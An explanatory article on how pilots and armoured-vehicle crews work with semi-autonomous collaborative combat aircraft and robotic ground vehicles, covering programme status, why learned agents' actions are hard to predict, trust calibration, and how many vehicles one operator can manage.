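# How Crews Work with Robotic Combat Aircraft and Armoured Vehicles Whose Actions Are Hard to Predict

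## What robotic combat partners are and who commands them

Robotic combat partners are uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles that work with a crewed aircraft or armoured vehicle and choose at least some of their own actions. The leading American example in the air is the collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet that flies missions with crewed fighters and carries out high-level orders from their pilots. The land counterpart is the robotic combat vehicle (RCV), an uncrewed and usually armed vehicle that soldiers run from a crewed vehicle nearby. Armed forces want these machines partly to increase their numbers, since they hope to buy them for much less than crewed ones, and partly to keep people away from the worst danger. In Shephard Media's *US Army to field first human-machine platoon in two years*, a US Army officer working on mixed units of soldiers and robots described the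 goal as "having machines, not soldiers, make first contact with the enemy".

Remotely piloted aircraft have been in use for decades. Robotic partners differ from them mostly in the situation of the person in charge. The crew of an older drone such as the MQ-9 Reaper sits in a ground station and has nothing else to fly. A fighter pilot with a CCA also has a jet to fly and perhaps an enemy to fight, and a soldier in an armoured vehicle may be under fire. Neither can attend to every movement of a second machine, so software has to make some of the choices. This software, called the *agent*, turns orders and sensor data into the machine's actions. Any action the crew did not anticipate is a *surprise*, whether it turns out right or wrong, and some surprises will occur. For example, if a CCA unexpectedly leaves its patrol, that is a surprise whether it left because its sensors picked up a missile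 launch or because of a software error.

### One team in the air, one on the ground

In early October 2026, the pilot of an F-22, a single-seat fighter, directed a YFQ-44A in flight. The YFQ-44A is Anduril's prototype of a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA). The Y marks a prototype, the F a fighter and the Q an uncrewed aircraft, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force designates two Mission Design Series for collaborative combat aircraft*. *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the pilot acted as an airborne "quarterback" and gave high-level directives, which the uncrewed jet's software interpreted and executed in real time.

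An earlier flight with a stand-in aircraft, the MQ-20 Avenger, helps show what such a directive contains. According to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026), the F-22 pilot told the MQ-20 to perform tactical manoeuvres, adjust its waypoints, fly a combat air patrol and carry out simulated engagements. So the pilot decides what the aircraft does and roughly where, and the agent works out the headings, speeds and turns. Weapons are a partial exception. When a YFQ-44A fired a missile at a digital target in July 2026, the U.S. Air Force stressed that people kept oversight of the weapon's release.

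General Atomics' FQ-42 is to do the same kind of work. Both designs flew beside crewed fighters in the summer of 2026, but D'Urso (2026) pointed out in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that the fighters did not control them on those flights. A photograph of a fighter and a CCA in formation is therefore poor evidence that the fighter's pilot commands the CCA. The person in command is not always a fighter pilot. At Edwards Air Force Base in California, airmen of the Experimental Operations Unit, a squadron-sized group that works out how to use CCAs, ran a series of YFQ-44A sorties. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* quotes the unit's commander as saying that no engineer or test pilot was controlling the prototypes.

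The ground team is larger. Its soldiers operate the robotic vehicles from a crewed armoured one, called the *control vehicle*. In the layout the US Army began testing with soldiers in 2020, this was a modified Bradley, a tracked infantry carrier. A driver and a gunner operated the Bradley itself. Four more soldiers sat at screens in the rear and controlled two robots, with one soldier driving each robot and another operating its cameras and weapon. Their commander decided where the robots went, much as with any other vehicle.

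One F-22 pilot directed a CCA while also flying a fighter, whereas each ground robot took the full attention of at least two people. In 2025, Lt. Gen. Robert Rasch, who ran the Army office responsible for mixed units, said he wanted to move from four operators per robot to "one operator controlling four robots with their payloads" (Breaking Defense, *Army negotiating contract for autonomy software for robotic initiative*, 2025). The ground robots need more people because they can do less without a person at the controls.

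### From teleoperation to agents

*Teleoperation* is at one end of the range. A person drives or flies the vehicle remotely and makes each control input. The operator steers and brakes using video from the vehicle's cameras, which arrives over a radio link that also carries the commands back. If the link is slow, the vehicle responds late, and if it breaks, the vehicle has no driver. But the operator can usually predict what the vehicle will do, because the operator chooses its actions.

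Fixed scripts are a step further along, because the person no longer makes each input. A soldier marks points on a map for the vehicle to drive to in order, or an engineer writes a rule that the vehicle stops or retraces its route when it loses the radio signal. Someone who knows the script can still predict what the machine will do, at least as long as the ground matches the map.

In the most autonomous systems, the crew gives an order and the agent chooses how to carry it out. For example, if the task is to watch a valley from a ridge, a teleoperator steers the vehicle up the slope and around each rock. With a script, the operator plots the route and the stopping point. With an agent, the operator orders the vehicle to watch the valley, and the software selects the route and the stopping point. It may also choose a new position when smoke drifts across the view. This frees much of the crew's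 time and attention, but the crew has to anticipate the software's choices.

A single machine can move along this range during one flight. The F-22 pilot's order to change a waypoint was close to a script for the MQ-20, whereas the order to carry out a simulated engagement left far more to the software. It therefore makes more sense to place tasks on the range than vehicles, and a pilot learns rather little from hearing a whole aircraft called "autonomous".

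With that caution, the new aircraft sit toward the agent end. The Air Force intends CCAs to fly themselves and to carry out strikes, reconnaissance or jamming "with minimal direction from the pilots" of the crewed aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. In November 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that Hivemind, an agent from Shield AI, had flown several CCAs in formation and executed tactics against other aircraft beyond visual range. It is harder to judge how much latitude the software had in these tests, because the Air Force's phrases for what the jet did under the F-22 pilot's direction, such as "dynamic flight maneuvers", could describe either an agent that picks its own manoeuvres or one that runs through a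 prepared set on command. The Air Force calls the aircraft semi-autonomous.

Ground vehicles have relied much more than aircraft on teleoperation, with waypoint driving where the terrain allowed it. This is mainly because the ground has far more obstacles than the air at altitude. A ground vehicle meets ditches, mud, branches and people every few metres, and its software has to distinguish tall grass it can drive through from a log lying in the grass. The US Army spent years writing its own driving software, the Robotic Technology Kernel. Breaking Defense reported that delays mounted, along with doubts about whether the software would work for the Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV), and that by 2025 the Army was turning to commercial suppliers. Some of these suppliers have shown more independent driving. According to The Washington Times (2026), an uncrewed Ripsaw M5, a tracked vehicle running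 Overland AI's software, cleared mines autonomously in a demonstration. Mine clearing is a narrow, slow task with a known lane to follow, so this brings ground vehicles closer to the autonomy of aircraft but not level with it.

### Trust, reliance and mental models

Once a machine makes choices, the crew has to decide how much to let it do without stepping in. Research on that decision takes most of its terms from John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review that brought together work on trust between people, trust in organisations and trust in machines.

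*Trust* is a person's willingness to depend on the machine when something is at stake. It is an attitude, so a pilot who feels at ease with an FQ-44 flying close behind in cloud trusts it, whatever the pilot then does. *Reliance* is what the person does, such as leaving the machine alone, checking it or overriding it. The same pilot relies on the FQ-44 by looking away from its display for two minutes to deal with a radar contact. Trust and reliance often go together, but not always. A soldier who distrusts a robot's steering may still leave it alone because a more urgent task has come up, and one who trusts it completely may keep checking because the platoon's orders require it. Lee and See argued that trust guides reliance but does not determine it, and that this guidance matters most when a machine is too complex for its user to understand fully, as an agent in combat is for the pilot directing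 it.

The aim was less to raise trust than to match it to the machine. *Calibrated trust* fits how reliable the machine is at the task in hand. In an invented example, a robotic vehicle completes 95 of 100 runs on gravel tracks without help, but only 60 of 100 in tall grass. An operator with calibrated trust lets it run on gravel and is wary of it in the grass. *Overtrust* is more trust than the machine's reliability warrants. An operator who feels equally safe in both places might be reading a map when the vehicle drives into a ditch. *Undertrust* is less trust than the machine's reliability warrants. An operator who once saw the vehicle hit a log might insist on steering by hand along every gravel track, and have no attention left for the camera that would have shown an ambush.

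Lee and See added two refinements that matter for machines with uneven abilities. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If the vehicle's success rate drops from 95 to 60 percent and the operator's trust barely changes, resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. An operator who trusts the robot's driving but doubts its target recognition has more specific trust than one who trusts all its functions equally. A crew can therefore have about the right amount of trust on average and still rely on the machine at the wrong times.

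To calibrate, a crew member needs a *mental model*, a working idea of what the machine will do and where it fails. For example, an operator might think, "It stops when grass hides the ground, so I will send it round by the track." This model is useful even if the operator doesn't know how the software interprets images. A mental model can also be wrong for a long time without the operator noticing. If the vehicle is actually stopping because of shadows cast by the grass on the training area, the operator's rule will work until a cloudy day, when there are no shadows to stop it.

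### Where the programmes stand in December 2026

The aircraft are well ahead of the armoured vehicles. On 17 June 2026 the US Air Force ordered both CCA designs into production, General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44, with at least 150 aircraft due by the end of the decade. Air & Space Forces Magazine gave the cost goal as a third of the price of an F-35 fighter, or less than roughly $30 million each. Two months before the order, a YFQ-42A had crashed shortly after take-off in California. Test flights of that type stopped for about six weeks and resumed in May with a software fix. *Vengeance and Fury* (Stassis, 2026) reported that in September the Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, raised the goal to at least 500 aircraft in service by 2032 and named the FQ-42 Vengeance and the FQ-44 Fury. The eventual goal is about 1,000. If the Air Force takes only its minimum of 150 by 2030, the fleet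 would have to more than triple in two years to reach 500 by 2032.

No operational squadron flies CCAs yet. *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the current goal is for them to enter service around the end of the decade. The plan is for F-22 pilots to be the first to control them from the air, followed by pilots of the F-35 and the future F-47. At the start of December, two prototypes of each design flew from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise.

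The Air Force is buying the software agent separately from the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* lists six companies that may supply the software. Three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI, are competing to become the main supplier, with a choice due by summer 2027. A common government-owned architecture is supposed to let any of the six companies' software run on different aircraft. The Air Force will pay the full licence fee only for software that meets operators' needs, so crews' opinions have some effect on what the companies are paid. However, two FQ-44s that look identical could run different agents, and one aircraft could behave differently after an update, so a pilot's mental model has to account for the software version as well as the type of jet.

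Other countries are building similar aircraft. Boeing initially developed the MQ-28 Ghost Bat for the Royal Australian Air Force, and it flew earlier in 2026 in Valiant Shield 26, a large Pacific exercise, with the American Experimental Operations Unit involved (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF 'Fighter Drones' Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). Russia flew its S-70 Okhotnik, a large uncrewed jet, beside a crewed Su-57 fighter as early as 2019.

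The American ground programme has gone less well. The Army began the RCV in 2019 and planned light, medium and heavy versions. In early 2025 industry sources heard that Textron's Ripsaw 3 had won the competition, but around the same time Army leaders put the programme on a list of cuts. The programme ended in its original form that May. IDGA's *From RCV to UGCRV the Army Resets Its Unmanned Ground Strategy* (2026) attributes the decision to complexity and rising cost. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up* also cites doubts about whether the vehicle would survive in battle. By August 2025 the Army had started a cheaper successor, the Unmanned Ground Commercial Robotic Vehicle, capped at $650,000 per vehicle.

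The Army has also been planning mixed platoons of soldiers and robots, which it calls human-machine integrated formations. In August 2025, Rasch's office intended to fit commercial software to two platoons' worth of existing robots and return them to soldiers for an exercise at the National Training Center in California between October and December 2026. The first regular platoons, in both armoured and infantry versions, were to follow around fiscal year 2027, which began in October 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Army Aims To Have First Human-Machine Integrated Formation Platoons In FY '27*.

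The US Army is again moving responsibility for this work. Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*, reported that a memo of 1 October 2026 directed the Army's vice chief of staff to establish a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. Lawrence (2026), in *Three-star will head Army's new autonomy command*, reported that the command will start with systems for the corps, a formation of tens of thousands of soldiers. Its early work will therefore be well above the level of a control vehicle's crew.

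## Why a robotic partner's actions are hard to predict

Maj. Greg Search, a test pilot, was the first in the US Air Force to operate a CCA. In the autumn of 2025, Search's job was to take over the jet if the agent needed overriding. In *A Rulebook for Surprises* (2026), Search describes the first time the autonomy software flew one of these aircraft live. The agent had to hold an altitude and an airspeed and stay inside an area on a map, so its main remaining choice was which way to turn. It made what Search calls an inappropriate turn. Search then commanded a heading the team had planned beforehand, because another turn in an unexpected direction might have caused a mid-air collision.

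An ordinary autopilot could have flown this task easily, since it follows turning rules that engineers wrote in advance. Search's other case, a hypothetical one, is just as simple. A CCA is patrolling a marked area when one corner becomes unavailable. A human pilot would adjust the route slightly and carry on. For the agent, in Search's phrase, "the option space explodes", and it may cut across the corner to cover more ground when the crew expected it to follow the boundary.

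Closing a corner removes routes and adds none, but it can leave the crew with several likely routes to consider instead of one. Before the change, a circuit around the edge may have been clearly the best route. Afterwards, following the new edge, cutting across the remaining area and flying a smaller loop might all score about equally well by the agent's measure.

Search doesn't explain why the first agent turned as it did. The cause might have been its training, data, software or something else, and the turn could have looked the same from the cockpit in every case.

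### Learned behaviour and the limits of training

An agent's *policy* is the part that takes in the current situation as a set of numbers and chooses an action. Engineers can write a policy as rules or produce one by *reinforcement learning*. During training, a program tries actions in a simulator, gaining points for good results and losing them for bad ones, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more likely.

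In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies...*, Bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues (2026) built both rule-based and learned partners to help a person herd virtual cattle into a circle. They based the rule-based policy on how people played. It picks the animal at the smallest angle from the herder, as measured from the circle, and then moves on to the next nearest. If two animals are almost in line with the circle, it goes for the farther one and collects the other on the way back. Anyone who knows these rules can make a fair guess at what the partner will do next.

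The learned policies received the position and velocity of every herder and animal. Two layers of 128 simulated neurons turned these into a single number from 0 to 5, which indicated which animal to chase, if any. Over 150 million simulated steps of training, the policy earned points for each animal it penned, lost twice as many for each escape, and lost a tiny amount as time passed. An engineer could print the strength of every connection, of which there are 16,384 between the two layers alone, without finding a rule like "take the far animal first", and the human partner sees only the machine setting off toward a particular cow.

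Combat pilots have had the same experience in a real jet. In the Have Remy project, students at the US Air Force Test Pilot School and Lockheed Martin trained agents to dodge missiles, then flew at least five of them in the autumn of 2025 on the X-62A, a heavily modified two-seat F-16. Each agent took in data on a simulated missile and put out control movements. Aerospace America reported that the crews mostly saw rolls and weaves they recognised. But once, an agent that was turning left banked right and pushed the nose away, which lifted the crew out of their seats. Pilots tend to avoid that kind of turn partly because the human body tolerates it badly. An agent's training doesn't account for this unless engineers include it in the agent's score. The crew also couldn't have judged the move by whether the missile missed, because some of the scenarios were impossible to survive.

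A learned policy also produces an action when the situation is unlike anything in its training. Nothing in the basic design makes it stop or warn anyone, so the crew sees a machine that was performing well start to perform badly with no obvious cause. People are poor at predicting where this will happen because they judge difficulty by what is hard for people. Search's example is an agent trained for close air support (attacks near friendly troops) inside a rectangular area. It may adapt more easily to a strike mission than to close air support in an area of another shape, although a human pilot would find the change of mission much harder.

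Engineers have two main ways to narrow the gap between training in simulation and real flight. One is to make the simulator more realistic. According to *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026), more of what an agent learns carries over to a real aircraft when the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons are closer to the real ones. The other way is to vary the simulated conditions so widely that they include those of real flight. Have Remy combined the two, starting its agents in simplified simulations with randomised conditions and moving the best to more realistic ones. Participants judged that the agents' skills carried over to live flight. That is encouraging for missile evasion over a test range, but a crew still can't predict from it what an agent will do in conditions absent from both the simulators and the range.

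### Bad data, lost links and new software

A policy responds to its data, and the data can be wrong. Suppose dust blows across a track and a robotic vehicle's software classes the cloud as a wall. The vehicle stops, which would be sensible if the wall were real, but the soldiers in the control vehicle can see the open track and are baffled. Accurate data can surprise people too. If a CCA's sensors pick up an aircraft that the fighter's sensors have missed, a correct turn toward it will look like an error to the pilot. Search advises operators to compare the quality of the sensor data in training with the quality of what the agent gets on live missions.

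Radio problems make a robotic partner harder to predict. An older drone that loses contact with its pilot follows a fixed set of approved actions, so the pilot knows roughly where it will go. An agent may have far more freedom, and it might keep carrying out its last order after the crew have changed the plan. A slow link can also mislead the crew. At 500 knots an aircraft covers about 250 metres each second, so a display running two seconds late shows it about half a kilometre behind its real position.

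*Search* counts the crew's attention as part of the agent's input. A fighter pilot racing to intercept an enemy may be able to give only one command every five minutes. Between commands, the agent receives no new orders, much as if its communications were jammed. The busiest pilots therefore leave the most to the agent and have the least time to watch what it does.

After a software update, a robotic partner may respond differently to exactly the same input, so its crew can be surprised even in a familiar situation. Some of these changes are improvements and some are bugs, and Search warns that even "ten thousand years of perfect training data" won't protect an agent from a bug in its latest update. The fault may also lie outside the agent. A YFQ-42A crashed in April 2026 because of a newly designed autopilot, the president of General Atomics told Aviation Week in *General Atomics President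 Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*. Someone watching a CCA fly strangely is unlikely to know which piece of software is responsible.

When several machines operate together, each one's movements become part of the others' input. If two robotic vehicles meet on a narrow track and each has learned to give way, both may stop, or both may back up and try again, even though either would behave well alone. An extreme case comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and depend on a limited number of hints. In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) paired learned agents from separate training runs, and the pairs scored only slightly more than zero. Such agents can do very well with copies of themselves because they develop private conventions about what a hint means, but an unfamiliar partner doesn't know them.

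This matters for the plan to let several companies' software run on different CCAs. The common architecture doesn't ensure that two companies' agents will interpret each other's manoeuvres correctly, so two well-tested aircraft might behave strangely together.

### What the X-62A flights showed

Much of what is publicly known about flying with learned agents comes from the X-62A aircraft, also called VISTA. In late 2022, the Test Pilot School and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, began letting agents fly it under the Air Combat Evolution programme. EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory supplied the first agents, according to DARPA (2023). A safety pilot was on board each time.

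The aircraft also had an older safeguard that worked without the pilot. It monitored more than 200 limits, and when the jet approached one, it disconnected the agent, steadied the aircraft and gave control to the safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the experience can be "disconcerting", because for a moment things still seem to be getting worse. But the safeguard allowed the team to let what Gray called "completely unproven robots" pull hard turns at no more risk than normal F-16 flying. The team only had to know the limits at which the safeguard would disconnect the agent, so it did not have to predict the agent's choices.

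In September 2023 the agents flew dogfights against a crewed F-16. They began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose passes within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reported that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The team sometimes revised the flight-control software within a day, according to Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Not every changed line alters how a jet flies, but a pilot returning after a week could easily have been flying with what was in effect a different agent.

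Col. James Valpiani, who ran the school, said the agents "performed well in general". Officials kept the number of wins secret. During the dogfights, the safety pilots never had to use the switch that disengages the agent, and according to a DARPA video, the aircraft never broke human norms for safe flight. This is good evidence that the flying was safe, but weaker evidence that anyone on board could have predicted what the agent would do next, since a safe manoeuvre can still be a complete surprise. Valpiani also pointed out that a learned system's reasoning can be opaque and that there was no way to certify an aircraft under its control.

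The flights left out much of what a CCA will face. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, lists real sensors, contested conditions, uncooperative opponents and missions other than air-to-air combat among the things missing from VISTA. The developers also had a fixed task and a fixed set of inputs and actions.

Later flights have begun to fill some of these gaps. In May 2024 Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, rode in the X-62A while an agent flew it at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed aircraft, as Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*. The Have Remy flights followed in 2025. In April 2026 an agent steered the jet using live data from an infrared sensor, whereas earlier agents had used simulated data. AVweb's *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*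 reports 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights.

The school ran a second set of tests that month, which Kohler describes in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. It put an outside company's agent on the jet and tested safety rules meant to keep an autonomous vehicle within limits its users had set. Such rules would help a crew even if the agent stayed as opaque as before, because a pilot who couldn't predict the aircraft's next turn would still know some places it wouldn't go.

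By July 2026 agents were no longer limited to one unusual aircraft. DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was controlling an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, which engineers had converted for autonomy tests at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. This flight and the control of a YFQ-44A from an F-22 that October make the old question of whether an agent can fly a fighter safely less pressing than how well people can work with one.

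### Why a better agent can be a worse partner

A more capable machine may not be easier to work with, because crews learn a machine's weaknesses and arrange their attention around them. In an invented example, a robotic vehicle handles 90 of 100 situations on a route correctly and fails at the other 10, all of them water crossings. Its operator learns this and takes over at water, so the team makes no errors. After an update, the vehicle handles 95 situations correctly. It now manages every crossing but fails at five gates that the old version got through. The operator still watches at the water but reads a map at the gates, so the team makes five errors.

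Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, called this property *compatibility*, meaning how well an update fits what users learned from the earlier version. One simple measure is the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right, which in the example is 85 out of 90, or 94 percent. On three high-stakes classification tasks, in which software sorts cases into categories, they found that the usual training methods did not produce compatible updates. They proposed adding a penalty for new errors during retraining, which lets the developer choose how much accuracy to trade for compatibility. The tasks did not involve driving, but the problem should be at least as bad in a vehicle, where a surprised operator may have only seconds to recover.

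People can also dislike working with a partner that scores well. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with each of two partners, without knowing which was which. SmartBot followed rules, while Other-Play was a learned agent trained to cooperate with unfamiliar partners. Scores did not differ significantly, but people preferred SmartBot and rated it higher for trust, reliability and mutual understanding.

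One player scored 70 points over three games with the learned agent and 35 with SmartBot, but still gave SmartBot the strongest preference the questionnaire allowed. Another complained of the learned agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Some players reported low workload with the learned agent because they had given up trying to cooperate with it, so a low workload score in any test of a robotic partner may mean that the person has stopped trying to work with it.

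Hanabi players who considered themselves experienced rated the learned agent lower than novices did, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggested that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which helps them less when a partner acts outside the usual patterns. If that is right, fighter pilots and experienced tank crews may like such partners less than the volunteers in most experiments do. The sample was small, though, and Hanabi probably exaggerates the problem because the game is about reading a partner's intentions.

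Those results are now five years old. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, repeated the exercise with 241 people and a wider set of measures. The final score predicted people's preferences less well than measures such as how diverse an agent's actions were and how well it could work with other AI agents. That supports the older finding that people don't simply like the partner they win with.

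Other experiments show that the way engineers train an agent strongly affects how people rate it and how well they perform with it. In *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026), a learned robot partner produced the lowest workload but also the lowest trust. People rated a fine-tuned version of it most trustworthy, above a rule-based robot. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) tested an agent that tries to predict what its human partner will do. People rated its predictability 4.83 on average, against 3.33 and 3.11 for two other agents, and did better at the task with it. In a test with 119 people reported in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), an agent that adjusts to its partner's strategy achieved higher team scores than two alternatives.

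The herding experiment tempers this optimism. Bin Kamruddin and colleagues trained one learned partner with copies of itself and another with a rule-based partner, which followed a handful of readable rules and stood in for a human. Sixty-two students then each herded with one of the three. Teams with the rule-based partner herded most like two people. Teams with the learned partner trained alongside it came second, and teams with the one trained only with copies of itself came last.

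People seem to dislike learned partners whose training did nothing to make their actions understandable to humans, rather than learned partners in general. It is uncertain how far this applies to combat, because these sessions were short and nobody's life depended on the machine. Combat agents also need to be hard for an enemy to predict, and some of what makes a manoeuvre confusing to an opponent may also confuse the crew.

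### Randomness, ignorance and novelty

Crews can mean three things when they call a machine unpredictable. The first is that the machine is random, in that the same inputs can lead to different actions. Some learned policies assign a probability to each action, say 70 percent to turning left and 30 percent to turning right, and then choose one at random according to those probabilities. Small variations in sensor readings or software timing can have a similar effect. The Air Force described the X-62A's agents as "non-deterministic".

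Another reason is that the crew doesn't know what the machine will do, even though it would do the same thing every time. Search suggests that this is often the case. According to Search, an agent's behaviour can look random when it is the output of a trained model working on the data it receives, so testers can measure its tendencies.

Real novelty is a situation that neither the training nor the tests contained, and even the engineers can't say what the agent will do. The patrol area with the missing corner could be a case of ignorance or of novelty. If the agent practised on hundreds of irregular areas, it has settled habits that a crew could learn, but if it only ever saw rectangles, there may be no habit to learn.

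Engineers can often separate the three after a flight by replaying the recorded inputs through the same software. If the action changes between replays, there is randomness in the machine. If it stays the same, they can check whether the situation resembled anything in the training and test records. A crew in the air can't do this, which is partly why Search calls for a manual to help operators judge surprising behaviour, and why designers have tried displays that show a machine's planned actions.

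Familiarity alone solves the problem only when an agent is hard to predict because the pilot doesn't know its habits. A pilot who has flown 50 patrols with an agent may learn that it cuts corners, and won't be surprised when it does so again. If the agent's policy is random, practice teaches the pilot only the odds. The pilot learns that the aircraft usually breaks left and can leave room on both sides, but still can't know which way it will go this time. Fifty uneventful patrols do little to prepare the pilot for how the agent will act in new conditions, and they may do harm, because the pilot may be less watchful when conditions change. New conditions call for broader training of the agent, firm limits on where it can go, or orders that keep it to conditions testers have already covered.

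## Giving orders, and how many vehicles one crew can manage

Crews narrow an agent's choices mainly through the orders they give it. A loose order such as "patrol over there" takes a few seconds to give but leaves the agent plenty of room to do something unexpected. Fixing every waypoint reduces that room but takes longer, and a pilot who spends a minute on each aircraft can't manage many of them.

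### From the tablet to the aircraft and back

On 13 February 2026, an F-22 pilot gave orders to an MQ-20 on a tablet running Bashi, according to Autonodyne (2026), the Boston company that makes the program. One order was to fly a combat air patrol, which means staying in a set area and watching for enemy aircraft. An order like this starts a task that the agent already has the software to perform, which the developers call a skill.

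The F-22 needed extra equipment to send the order to the other jet. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* describes the equipment that Lockheed Martin, General Atomics and the radio maker L3Harris used on an earlier flight over Nevada, in October 2025, with a different tablet program. Each aircraft carried a new radio, and a datalink called BANSHEE connected the two. In the F-22, the tablet worked through an add-on computer called GRACE, which The Aviationist describes as a way to install software outside the F-22's usual set.

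The agent then works out how to do what the pilot asked. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* (2026) says the software on the February flight used the MQ-20's own sensors to "make independent decisions", but doesn't list them. On a patrol, the agent has to choose at least when to turn and how hard.

The companies have described the reports sent back to the pilot in less detail than the orders. The fullest account comes from a test in which an F-35 pilot used a cockpit tablet to direct an MQ-20 through satellites in low orbit. According to General Atomics' May 2026 announcement, the MQ-20 sent back "autonomous responses" to the orders. The pilot also told it to pass on tracks from ADS-B, the signal that many aircraft use to broadcast their own position. A pilot has to find time for both kinds of report, but this one had no flying to do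 because the F-35 was parked on the ground.

A reply can also leave out what the pilot most wants to know. If the agent confirms that it has accepted a patrol order, the pilot knows the message arrived but not which way the aircraft will turn first.

In 2025, the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E each controlled two XQ-58A Valkyries, small uncrewed jets, in an air combat training scenario at Eglin Air Force Base. Hodges, in *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms*, wrote for the Air Force Research Laboratory that the flight reduced pilot workload, but gave no figures and did not say what the workload was compared with. Directing two extra aircraft can hardly be less work than directing none, so the claim is more plausible if the comparison is with steering the Valkyries by hand, or with doing the whole mission without them.

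When an F-22 pilot first directed a production-type CCA, in October 2026, the number of aircraft under one pilot's control went back down to one. D'Urso noted that the Air Force specified "a single YFQ-44A" in its announcement, and that Anduril had already worked on this kind of control in simulations and on the aircraft itself.

| Flight | Crewed aircraft | Uncrewed aircraft per pilot | What the pilot ordered |
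|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Florida | F-16C and F-15E | Two XQ-58As | Tasks in an air combat training scenario |
| October 2025, Nevada | F-22 | One MQ-20 | Tasks in a mock mission |
| February 2026, California | F-22 | One MQ-20 | Manoeuvres, new waypoints, a patrol, simulated engagements |
| Announced May 2026 | F-35, on the ground | One MQ-20 | Manoeuvres, new waypoints, passing on tracks |
| October 2026 | F-22 | One YFQ-44A | Manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks |

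### The fan-out formula

Researchers call the number of robots one person can run the *fan-out*. The usual formula is:

vehicles = NT / IT + 1

Neglect time (NT) is how long the operator can leave a vehicle alone before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator takes to attend to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a CCA can go 300 seconds without attention and then needs 30 seconds of it. While leaving the first aircraft alone, the pilot can attend to ten others for 30 seconds each, for a total of 11 aircraft. If the pilot has to steer constantly, as in teleoperation, NT is zero and the formula gives one vehicle.

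Measured fan-out varies a lot with the machine and the job. In *Plan or not* (2014), people directed a robot in a simulated search-and-rescue task while solving puzzles on the side. Fan-out was 1.66 for a robot that couldn't plan and 2.30 for one that could, which is still too low for one person to run three robots. By the formula, the robot that couldn't plan took up about 60 percent of the person's time, and the one that could took up about 43 percent.

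One person can manage more drones when the drones are newer and the job is easier. *FleetScape* (2026) describes a mixed-reality table for supervising fleets of inspection drones. In pilot studies, operators took about 51 seconds to re-plan a drone's route. Taking manual control after a collision warning or a lost GPS signal took 38 seconds, including 5 to understand the situation. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, and around half of those occasions were quick relaunches after charging. This works out at roughly ten drones per person.

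Both sets of figures leave out the delay before the operator gets to the vehicle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added this waiting time, WT, to the formula:

vehicles = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

Corbin, Kunzi and Yue's (2009) summary of the work, *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV's*, lists three kinds of waiting. A vehicle may wait while the operator works out what its problem is and fixes it, which is close to what IT already measures. It may wait in a queue while the operator deals with other vehicles. It may also wait because the operator hasn't yet noticed or understood a change, which the researchers call a loss of situation awareness.

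In the invented example, suppose each CCA waits an average of 60 seconds before the pilot starts to deal with it. The pilot can then manage 300 / 90 + 1, or about 4 aircraft instead of 11. Suppose also that the aircraft surprise the pilot often enough that the pilot checks each one after 150 seconds instead of 300. The result is then 150 / 90 + 1, or about 2.7, which rounds down to 2 aircraft in practice.

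The machines in the last step may not have got any worse. Neglect time (NT) depends partly on how long a vehicle can safely go without attention and partly on how long the pilot is willing to leave it. A pilot who doubts the agent will check early, and each needless check takes time the pilot could have spent on another aircraft.

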